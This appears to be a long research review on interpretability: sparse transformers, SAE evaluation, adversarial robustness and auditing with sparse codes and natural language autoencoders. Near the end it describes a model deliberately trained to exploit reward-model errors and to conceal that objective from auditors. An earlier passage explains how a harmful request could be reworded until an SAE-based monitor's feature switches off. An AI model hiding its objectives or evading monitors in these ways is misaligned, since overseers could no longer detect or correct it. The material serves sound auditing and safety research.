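A shorter account of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the test on one new sample. Every rate is lower on the stricter ten-sample test, but Drori's sparse model then has more than six times as many readable weights as his dense one, compared with about twice as many on the one-sample test. The two models have the same architecture and training text, so the comparison is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe.

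In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model are easy to explain if the zeros count too. If 1% of a model's weights are nonzero, explaining 15% of those brings the share of explained weights to 99.15%. Zeros are useful to an auditor because each one rules out a connection. But any hidden behaviour has to depend on the nonzero weights, and too few of those have descriptions to rule out such behaviour.

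The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the Python functions can use only nearby tokens and so cannot express conditions such as "this phrase refers to a person". The score for one weight in the quotation-mark circuit rose from −0.98 to 0.83 when functions could use the previous eight tokens as well as the current one. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the robust test.

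A description of this kind specifies when a weight matters, but not what it does. It may also fail on unusual inputs, because all the new text came from the same kind of source as the original. Such descriptions can still correct a simpler explanation. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most important incoming weights, six respond to such verbs, but three lower its activation for verbs of thought and seven respond to punctuation. An auditor who knew only the neuron's label would not know how the model distinguishes "said" from "thought".

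### Misleading weights between readable features

In a dense model, an auditor can translate activations into readable features and then calculate how strongly each feature affects another. These connections, called virtual weights, can be misleading even if every feature is clear, because features write to and read from the residual stream along overlapping directions. If 4,096 features had random directions in 256 dimensions, the closest match to any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.24 by chance. Two unrelated features can therefore have a substantial connection that the model's computation does not need.

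In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every connection between input tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens. There are 21 million direct connections from the 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to the 4,096 outputs. The total is about 331 million with the other paths, including those through four attention heads.

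In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct connection from "IN" raises the probability that the next token is "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

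Turner, Wu and Batson use two measures to identify such weights. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output, whether good or bad:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. If a connection adds 2 to the score of a single token, the variance is 4p(1 − p) and the effectiveness is half of that. The effectiveness is therefore 0.42 for a token with a probability of 30%, but 0.00002 for a token with a probability of one in 100,000. A large weight can have almost no effect if it raises the score of a token that is implausible in that context. The "utions" connection was about a thousand times less effective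 than the most effective connections from "IN", which raise the scores of sensible endings in capital letters.

A feature's largest weights sometimes do show what it responds to. One feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly favoured Chinese characters. Another became active at line breaks in code, but its largest incoming weights came from the token's position. Position also reached this feature through attention with the opposite sign, so the two effects nearly cancelled. An auditor who read either path alone would have thought that the feature tracked position.

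Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This suggests that most connections can be ignored on ordinary text. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, predictions became much worse. They estimate that nearly half the virtual weights are at least slightly helpful, so a better way of ranking them would probably not greatly reduce the number that must be kept. They suggest looking for a different set of features, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech.

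Like weak activations, a weight that has no effect on ordinary text might still matter on an unusual input that makes a normally implausible token plausible.

### Dictionaries tested against known neurons

Researchers normally cannot check whether a dictionary has found a model's real features, because nobody knows what those are. The Sparse Transformer is a partial exception. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but activates only eight on any token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight vectors from a known list. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, gave each a dictionary of 8,192 entries with eight active at a time, and checked whether the dictionaries recovered the neurons' vectors.

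For each neuron, they found the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity to the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The average similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, which correspond to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. Random directions would score about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance, but neither came close to matching the neurons' vectors exactly.

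The SAE's poor result is surprising because it only had to reproduce its own input, an easier task than the transcoder's, and the correct list of vectors would have been a valid solution. Korznikov and colleagues think the harder task helps because the transcoder must learn which inputs activate each neuron, while an SAE can choose any directions that are convenient for reconstruction. The SAE's error was small, at 3.8% on a normalised scale compared with 1% for the transcoder, so an auditor who judged the SAE by its reconstruction would have greatly overrated its features.

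The ranking stayed the same with different numbers of active entries and with other dictionary designs. SAEs scored from 0.365 to 0.469, and transcoders from 0.559 to 0.720. This is good evidence for using transcoders rather than SAEs to study what an MLP layer computes, but weaker evidence about how well either would do on a large dense model, whose neurons do not form such a simple list.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. For one dense neuron, the most influential sparse neurons were related to body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. A dense layer can therefore have a readable sparse description that can't be seen in any single neuron. The researchers knew the description here because they had built the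 sparse layer first.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, ran a related test with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 entries, of which an average of 20 were active.

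When every feature was equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features, which makes them less useful for finding rare behaviour. These percentages may not apply to language models, because the test used few dimensions and its features were independent of one another, unlike real ones.

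The researchers also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values. If standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned real features, these SAEs should fail them. The most successful version could adjust its feature directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It scored 0.87 for the quality of its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. It scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether single features identify concepts. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether one fact about a subject can be edited without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

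The high scores may partly reflect real learning, which would make these results less damaging than they look. This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting point is almost perpendicular to any particular feature. Training can therefore give a dictionary entry a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, which is higher than the SAE's average with the neurons of the Sparse Transformer.

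SAEs with completely fixed directions provide a cleaner comparison, with mixed results. They accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE of the same design. They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs. But on the single-feature test, one matched a normal SAE at 0.70. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries, enough for some to match almost any concept by chance.

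An earlier summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs "fail to reliably decompose neural network internals". In the revised paper, Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The weaker conclusion fits the evidence better because the TopK design did well in the simplest artificial test, and the fully fixed versions did noticeably worse on some of the real tests.

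### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Descriptions of SAE features can score well even when the language model's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the models' activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained network. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that words no longer had consistent representations, scores fell almost to chance.

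One possible reason SAEs can find sparse codes in networks with random weights is that the input is already sparse, because most words and concepts are absent from any given sentence. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and D contains the features' directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz. This changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z unchanged, so an SAE can still find a sparse code. Heap and colleagues showed with small networks that this structure can also survive a nonlinear layer, and that random layers may make activations look sparser. They do not know which effect matters more in transformers.

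In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs have found something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

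Other studies found a difference between trained and random networks. Researchers who applied SAEs to models of chess games found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, possibly because useful chess concepts are not already sparse in the record of moves. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model also found that description scores distinguished trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues saw a gap in their smallest models too, but it narrowed as the models grew. An auditor of a large model therefore cannot assume that the scores would reveal a dictionary full of simple word detectors. The auditor needs a randomised copy of the model for comparison, as with probes.

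## Whether restricted representations are less brittle

Restricting a network could reduce brittleness in three ways. The network might be harder to fool, its failures might be easier to predict, or its explanation might change less when the input changes slightly. The evidence is best for predictable failures, though it comes mostly from small models. Removing input dimensions seems to make a network harder to fool, but removing dimensions inside the network often makes it more vulnerable. Explanations based on sparse autoencoders are often brittle.

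### Input directions that the data do not use

An image's ambient dimension is the number of values that record it. This is usually far larger than its intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which images of that kind vary. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimate that the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have an intrinsic dimension of about 13 to 38, depending on the method, although each image has 784 pixels. An attack can stay within the region where the data lie, for example by reshaping a 5 until it looks like a 3, which may fool a person too. It can also move the image away from that region, for example by faintly changing the background, and a person will still see a 5.

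Bortolussi and Sanguinetti treated a network's response along unused directions as essentially random. Haldar and colleagues propose another source of vulnerability in theory: each cluster of examples has its own small, constant offset in these directions, as photographs from one camera might share a faint pattern. The offset helps to predict the label, so training puts weight on these directions, which an attacker can exploit. For two-layer networks, they proved that the change per pixel needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows. In simulations, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights improved robustness only slightly.

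Experiments on real images showed the same trend. Adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which gives a network more inputs but no more information, made networks easier to fool. Networks that distinguished dogs from churches were easier to fool at 320 by 320 pixels than at 64 by 64. All of them reached about 99% accuracy, and the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly differed between the two sizes (31 and 29 on one measure).

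These results support removing input dimensions that carry no useful information. Cropping the grey border would restore the original robustness. Shrinking a photograph should also help, because averaging neighbouring pixels cannot turn a change of at most ε per pixel into a larger one. A classifier that first shrinks its input is therefore at least as robust to such changes as it would be to direct attacks on the small image. Shrinking also removes detail, which may matter more for recognising a bird species than for telling a dog from a church.

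Removing every unused direction is much harder, because the region where the data lie is usually curved. Photographs of an object on a turntable, for example, form a curve that winds through many dimensions, so no flat projection onto one dimension would preserve it. Even a perfect projection would allow attacks that stay within the region.

### Attacks confined to part of the input

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how an attack's success rate changes when it can alter only some dimensions. They attacked an image classifier with 150,528 input dimensions, letting each attack change only a random subset of them. The success rate dropped sharply only when the subset contained less than about 10% of the dimensions.

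A linear score with D inputs and weights of ±1/√D shows why. An attacker who can change d of the inputs by at most ε each can move the score by ε × d/√D, which is d/D of the effect of changing them all. With a tenth of the inputs, the attacker has to change each one ten times as much to get the same effect. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares), the effect is multiplied by √(d/D) instead, so the change has to be about 3.2 times as long. Networks trained on three image datasets closely followed both rules. When Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the changes by these factors, the attack success curves for different subset sizes nearly coincided.

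By the first rule, an attacker who can reach only 1% of the inputs needs changes 100 times as large. A developer who projects inputs down to 1% of their dimensions would gain less, because the network would need retraining on the smaller inputs and its weights would be larger. After retraining, an attack's effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so keeping 1% of them weakens the attack tenfold. Random subsets may also make the network look safer than it is, because attacks can probably succeed more often in well-chosen subspaces. A projection that preserves the information in the data may also preserve the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

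### Interference between features

Removing input dimensions does nothing about overlap between features inside the network. If a layer stores features in superposition, the reading of feature j is

reading = a_j + Σ a_i × (v_j · v_i)

where a_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. Suppose a "cat" feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 400 other features. An attacker who raises each of those by only 0.05 raises the cat reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1, as much as a real cat might. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference normally stays small.

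Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition increased. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reproduced this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. The number of features per dimension correlated at about 0.99 with vulnerability to the kind of attack used in the original study. Gorton and Lewis then trained similar networks on attacked inputs, which made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

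To test a real network, Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used SAE reconstruction error as a substitute. With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Attacks also raised the average number of active SAE features in the last layer from 126 to 351. But an SAE trained on ordinary images might activate more features on any unusual image. The researchers also had no way to change superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it causes the network's vulnerability to attacks.

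### Predictable attacks in narrow layers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the amount of superposition with a bottleneck. They began with an artificial task and a linear network, which compresses an input x into h = Wx and scores class c as w_c · h. The small input change that most effectively switches the network's output from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j). Attacks found by a standard search method had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four, so superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable in this setting.

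They then put bottlenecks before the last layer of vision transformers that sort photographs into ten classes. If classes have overlapping directions, an attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car should also raise or lower the scores for other classes, such as ship and horse. They predicted these side effects from the last layer's weights and compared the predictions with the attacks' actual effects, leaving out the original and target classes.

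| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, someone with only the last layer's weights could predict the side effects well. Increasing the dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12 but hardly improved accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues take this flat accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity. The result also shows that reducing overlap in this one layer barely protects the network. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, because an attack uses whichever weakness requires the smallest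 change. Earlier layers could contain many other weaknesses.

The narrow networks were therefore easier to predict but no more robust. Sparse training has had a similar result. The bracket-counting circuit let researchers predict a failure on long lists that dense models also had.

A network can also develop a bottleneck without anyone adding one. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the last layer's activations varied mainly in 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

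### Real but fragile patterns

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can destroy. The constant offsets in Haldar and colleagues' theory would be an example. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly to make a network misclassify them, labelled the images with the wrong class and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the changes must have contained real information about the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can also explain this result, if attacks work by activating interfering combinations of useful circuits.

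The two explanations suggest different remedies. If overlap is the cause, a developer should give each feature its own dimension. If fragile patterns are the cause, the network will stay vulnerable until it stops using them, which may reduce its accuracy.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) suggests that training against attacks makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer to store and therefore less superposition. In toy networks trained on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training against attacks removed exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity he tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100.

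The match is perfect but not very surprising, because Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones. At the highest sparsity he tested, the attacker's total budget was roughly five times the size of an active weak feature. Still, his explanation could also apply to ResNet18. Its robust versions may be easier to reconstruct because they have discarded fragile features, so the ResNet18 evidence doesn't show that overlap made the original network vulnerable.

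### Fewer dimensions inside the network

Concentrating a network's computation in a few neurons or directions can make it more vulnerable to adversarial changes in its input. Suppose the squares of a layer's weights sum to 100. If the layer spreads this evenly over 100 directions, it multiplies a change along any of them by 1, but if it spreads it evenly over only four, it multiplies a change along any of those by 5, since 4 × 5² is also 100. An attacker who can change the layer's input along one of the four directions therefore gets five times the effect from a change of the same size.

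Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, derived limits on robustness from this idea and tested them on several kinds of image classifier. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Swin Transformer to read house numbers while penalising the use of many neurons. Increasing the penalty reduced accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 8.3%, but ordinary accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%. Training on attacked images made networks more robust overall, but the more concentrated ones remained more vulnerable.

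This is evidence against narrow layers as a defence, but it is much less relevant to sparse codes, because the networks relied on the same few neurons for every input, whereas a sparse code activates different units on different inputs. The results for weight sparsity are more mixed. In a small network, Barsbey and colleagues found that pushing individual weights towards zero could offset the harm from using few neurons, but not from using few directions. They also cite research in which moderate weight sparsity made networks more robust and extreme sparsity made them fragile again. Models that keep only one weight in a thousand may therefore be fragile, though evidence from image classifiers may not transfer to language models.

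### Small edits that change SAE features

A description of a model can be brittle even if the model is not. Suppose an SAE keeps only its highest-scoring feature, and the top two score 1.00 and 0.99. A change of 0.02 in one score can switch which feature is active, even though the activation vector has hardly moved. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies this weakness in TopK SAEs.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by replacing or adding a single token in a short text. They searched for the token that changed the active features most, and only about 20–30% of the active features stayed the same. Attacks on single features could switch off about 90% of those they targeted. Replacing one word with a synonym changed only 27–34% of the active features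 on average, and never switched the individually selected features on or off.

To check whether the attacks had changed the model's own representations, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. The broad properties therefore survived, but much else in the activations could have changed. Some features should change when a word does, and the model sometimes summarized the original and altered texts differently. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much of the brittleness comes from the SAE. The synonym results are harder to dismiss because a synonym should preserve most of the meaning.

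Brittle features are a problem for an auditor even if the model's behaviour is stable. Someone who wants to hide a harmful request from an SAE-based monitor could reword it until the relevant feature switches off. Even without an attacker, an auditor comparing two prompts might mistake a difference in wording for a difference in the model's reasoning. A feature label based on one set of texts may also fail on paraphrases. Testing a feature on many rewordings would catch some of these errors, but an attacker could search for a wording the auditor had not tried.

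Features can also change when the text stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and finds that stable features, those that recur, are easier to interpret. Descriptions of unstable features mention substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. An auditor could give more weight to stable features, though unstable ones may still help reconstruct the activations.

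Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, can also alter features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) keeps the SAE fixed while changing the model's weights, and reports damage that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can fail to reveal. An auditor who relies on SAE features should therefore check them on the version of the model that people will use.

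## Whether auditors find more with sparse representations

An explanation can be accurate and easy to read without helping anyone discover what is wrong with a model. The direct way to test whether an explanation helps is to give people or AI agents a model with a known flaw, vary their tools, and count how often they find the flaw. Many studies measure something easier, such as whether people can predict a model's output or whether a feature detects a concept the researchers chose in advance.

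### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Making a model easier to predict does not necessarily make its mistakes easier to catch. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each fact, and others saw only its predictions. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

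Participants who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the apartment itself.

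These participants were estimating prices, whereas an auditor looks for errors from the start, so the harm may not carry over to auditors. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat successful prediction as evidence of successful auditing.

Sparse layers have done better in a study of image classifiers. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Madry kept a trained network's features and refitted only its last layer, so that each class depended on at most a few dozen features instead of about two thousand. The classifiers stayed accurate, and people shown pictures of the features predicted the sparse versions' outputs better than the original ones'. Sparsity also helped people find spurious cues, which are patterns that appear with a class in the training photographs but have nothing to do with it. People can check all the features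 when there are only twenty, but with two thousand they have to check those with the largest weights and assume that the rest don't matter.

Only the last layer was sparse, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that are sparse throughout. Each feature was still computed from dense layers and could mix several meanings.

A sparse dictionary can make features easier to recognise. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 560 participants, who had to recognise the visual patterns that activate different units of an image network. Participants found this easier for directions from a sparse dictionary than for single neurons, and the advantage was largest in the deepest layers. Cammarata also found those layers the hardest to read in InceptionV1, but he blames its architecture, so the advantage might be smaller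 in a newer network. Even after recognising the patterns, an auditor still has to decide which of many thousands deserve attention.

### Concepts that researchers chose in advance

When researchers already know what they are looking for, SAEs have mostly performed worse than simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, using 113 datasets to test whether they could detect known properties of text. The tests included conditions in which a sparse code might help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

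In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse, particularly on the new kinds of request, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

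*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make Gemma 2 models write about a given concept, including prompting and steering, which changes a model's activations to change its output. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and steering with SAEs was not competitive. SAEs were also worse at detecting concepts than a method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

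Defenders of SAEs have two replies. Peng and colleagues argue that the advantage of a learned dictionary is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, which these tests don't measure. The other reply is that researchers picked the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out that a feature that is active on texts about a concept may do little to make the model write about it. When they chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and worked nearly as well as methods trained on labelled examples.

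The second reply defends steering but creates a problem for auditors, who usually choose features by their descriptions. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better descriptions are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models, and ranked them on both measures. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. After they selected features for their effect on the output, the correlation disappeared or became slightly negative. Developers therefore can't rely on descriptions to identify the SAE that is best for steering.

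### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which, unlike in these tests, participants had to discover an unknown flaw. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the chatbot on documents describing all the errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well. The only connection between the behaviours is that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the researchers concluded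 that the chatbot had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

The teams first investigated freely. They were then told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and the key step was finding the few documents that described the invented errors. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. Because it lacked both the training data and access to the model's activations, its failure doesn't show how much each mattered, although Anthropic considers the data crucial.

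Interviewing the model gave auditors clues about its hidden behaviour, but the model did not disclose it. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with a supposed private note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid the subject of reward models. In later experiments, the researchers had it write both sides of a conversation. It had learned to conceal the behaviour in the assistant's lines but not in the user's, where it eventually generated a question directly about that behaviour.

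### What the autoencoder added

The fastest team used an SAE, and one of its researchers found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models, and the training passages that activated it most were the incriminating documents.

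Anthropic found the documents equally well with a much simpler method, a search engine that ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The query was the same prompt used with the SAE. Both the prompt and the documents concern unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so neither method needed any information about what was hidden in the model, even though the SAE had seemed to extract a secret from it.

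The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text finds more recipes, but the SAE showed that while the model was writing the recipe, the active features included not only food and cooking but also errors in reward models. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

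This is the best evidence that a sparse code can help an audit, because it gave the auditor something that a search of the data did not. However, the relevant features were easy to recognise because the researchers had used a dedicated set of documents to plant a concept, and Anthropic warns that a real flaw may not come from such documents. The experiment also had only four teams, which differed in skill as well as tools, so it cannot show how much more often auditors succeed with an SAE than without one. Anthropic concluded that it still did not know whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

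### Translating activations into sentences

A year later, Anthropic researchers repeated the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in English instead of as a list of dictionary features. An NLA uses two more copies of the language model being studied.

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record the activation vector h at one token in a middle or late layer.
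2. A copy called the verbaliser receives h in place of a word's vector and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

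Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

An explanation can score well on this measure without being true or even readable, because the two copies could invent a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude. In early experiments without this step, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their scores went up. To look for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in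 the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other couplets were muddled. The explanation therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, but did not describe it completely or exactly.

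NLAs have also helped explain a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint. In five such conversations, each ending in a different language, references to the eventual language appeared early, while those to other languages stayed near zero. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, then searched the data and found such examples. This traced the behaviour to its cause, and the explanations only had to suggest where to look.

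### The auditing game without the data

The repeat of the auditing game is the most direct comparison between NLAs and SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had already built an AI agent that could win the game with an SAE, but only if the SAE's training data included the documents about invented errors. An auditor of a real model does not know which documents to include, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text only.

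The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. It won if its report not only listed the model's odd behaviours but also established that they exploited known errors in reward models.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
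| None | No reliable improvement | More wins |
| Initial training data only | No reliable improvement | No improvement |
| Data from all stages | No reliable improvement | More wins |

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. With the SAE, they saw features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for errors in reward models. A typical winning auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's explanations of the activations, some of which described the behaviour as a known error of reward models.

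A success rate of 12–15% is more useful if the auditor can try many times. At 13% per attempt, 20 independent attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, compared with about 46% at 3% per attempt. But a real audit has no answer key, so someone would have to recognise the two or three correct reports among the 20. The attempts may also fail for the same reason, which would make repeating them less helpful.

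The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because its verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model and so already contained information about the invented errors, whereas the SAE started with none. When the verbaliser describes chocolate in a recipe as a reward model's error, the description may come from the activation or from what the verbaliser had already learned. The source hardly matters to someone who only wants to find the flaw, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether reward models played any part in the model's computation at that moment. The SAE cannot add such information, because it only applies a fixed calculation to the activation.

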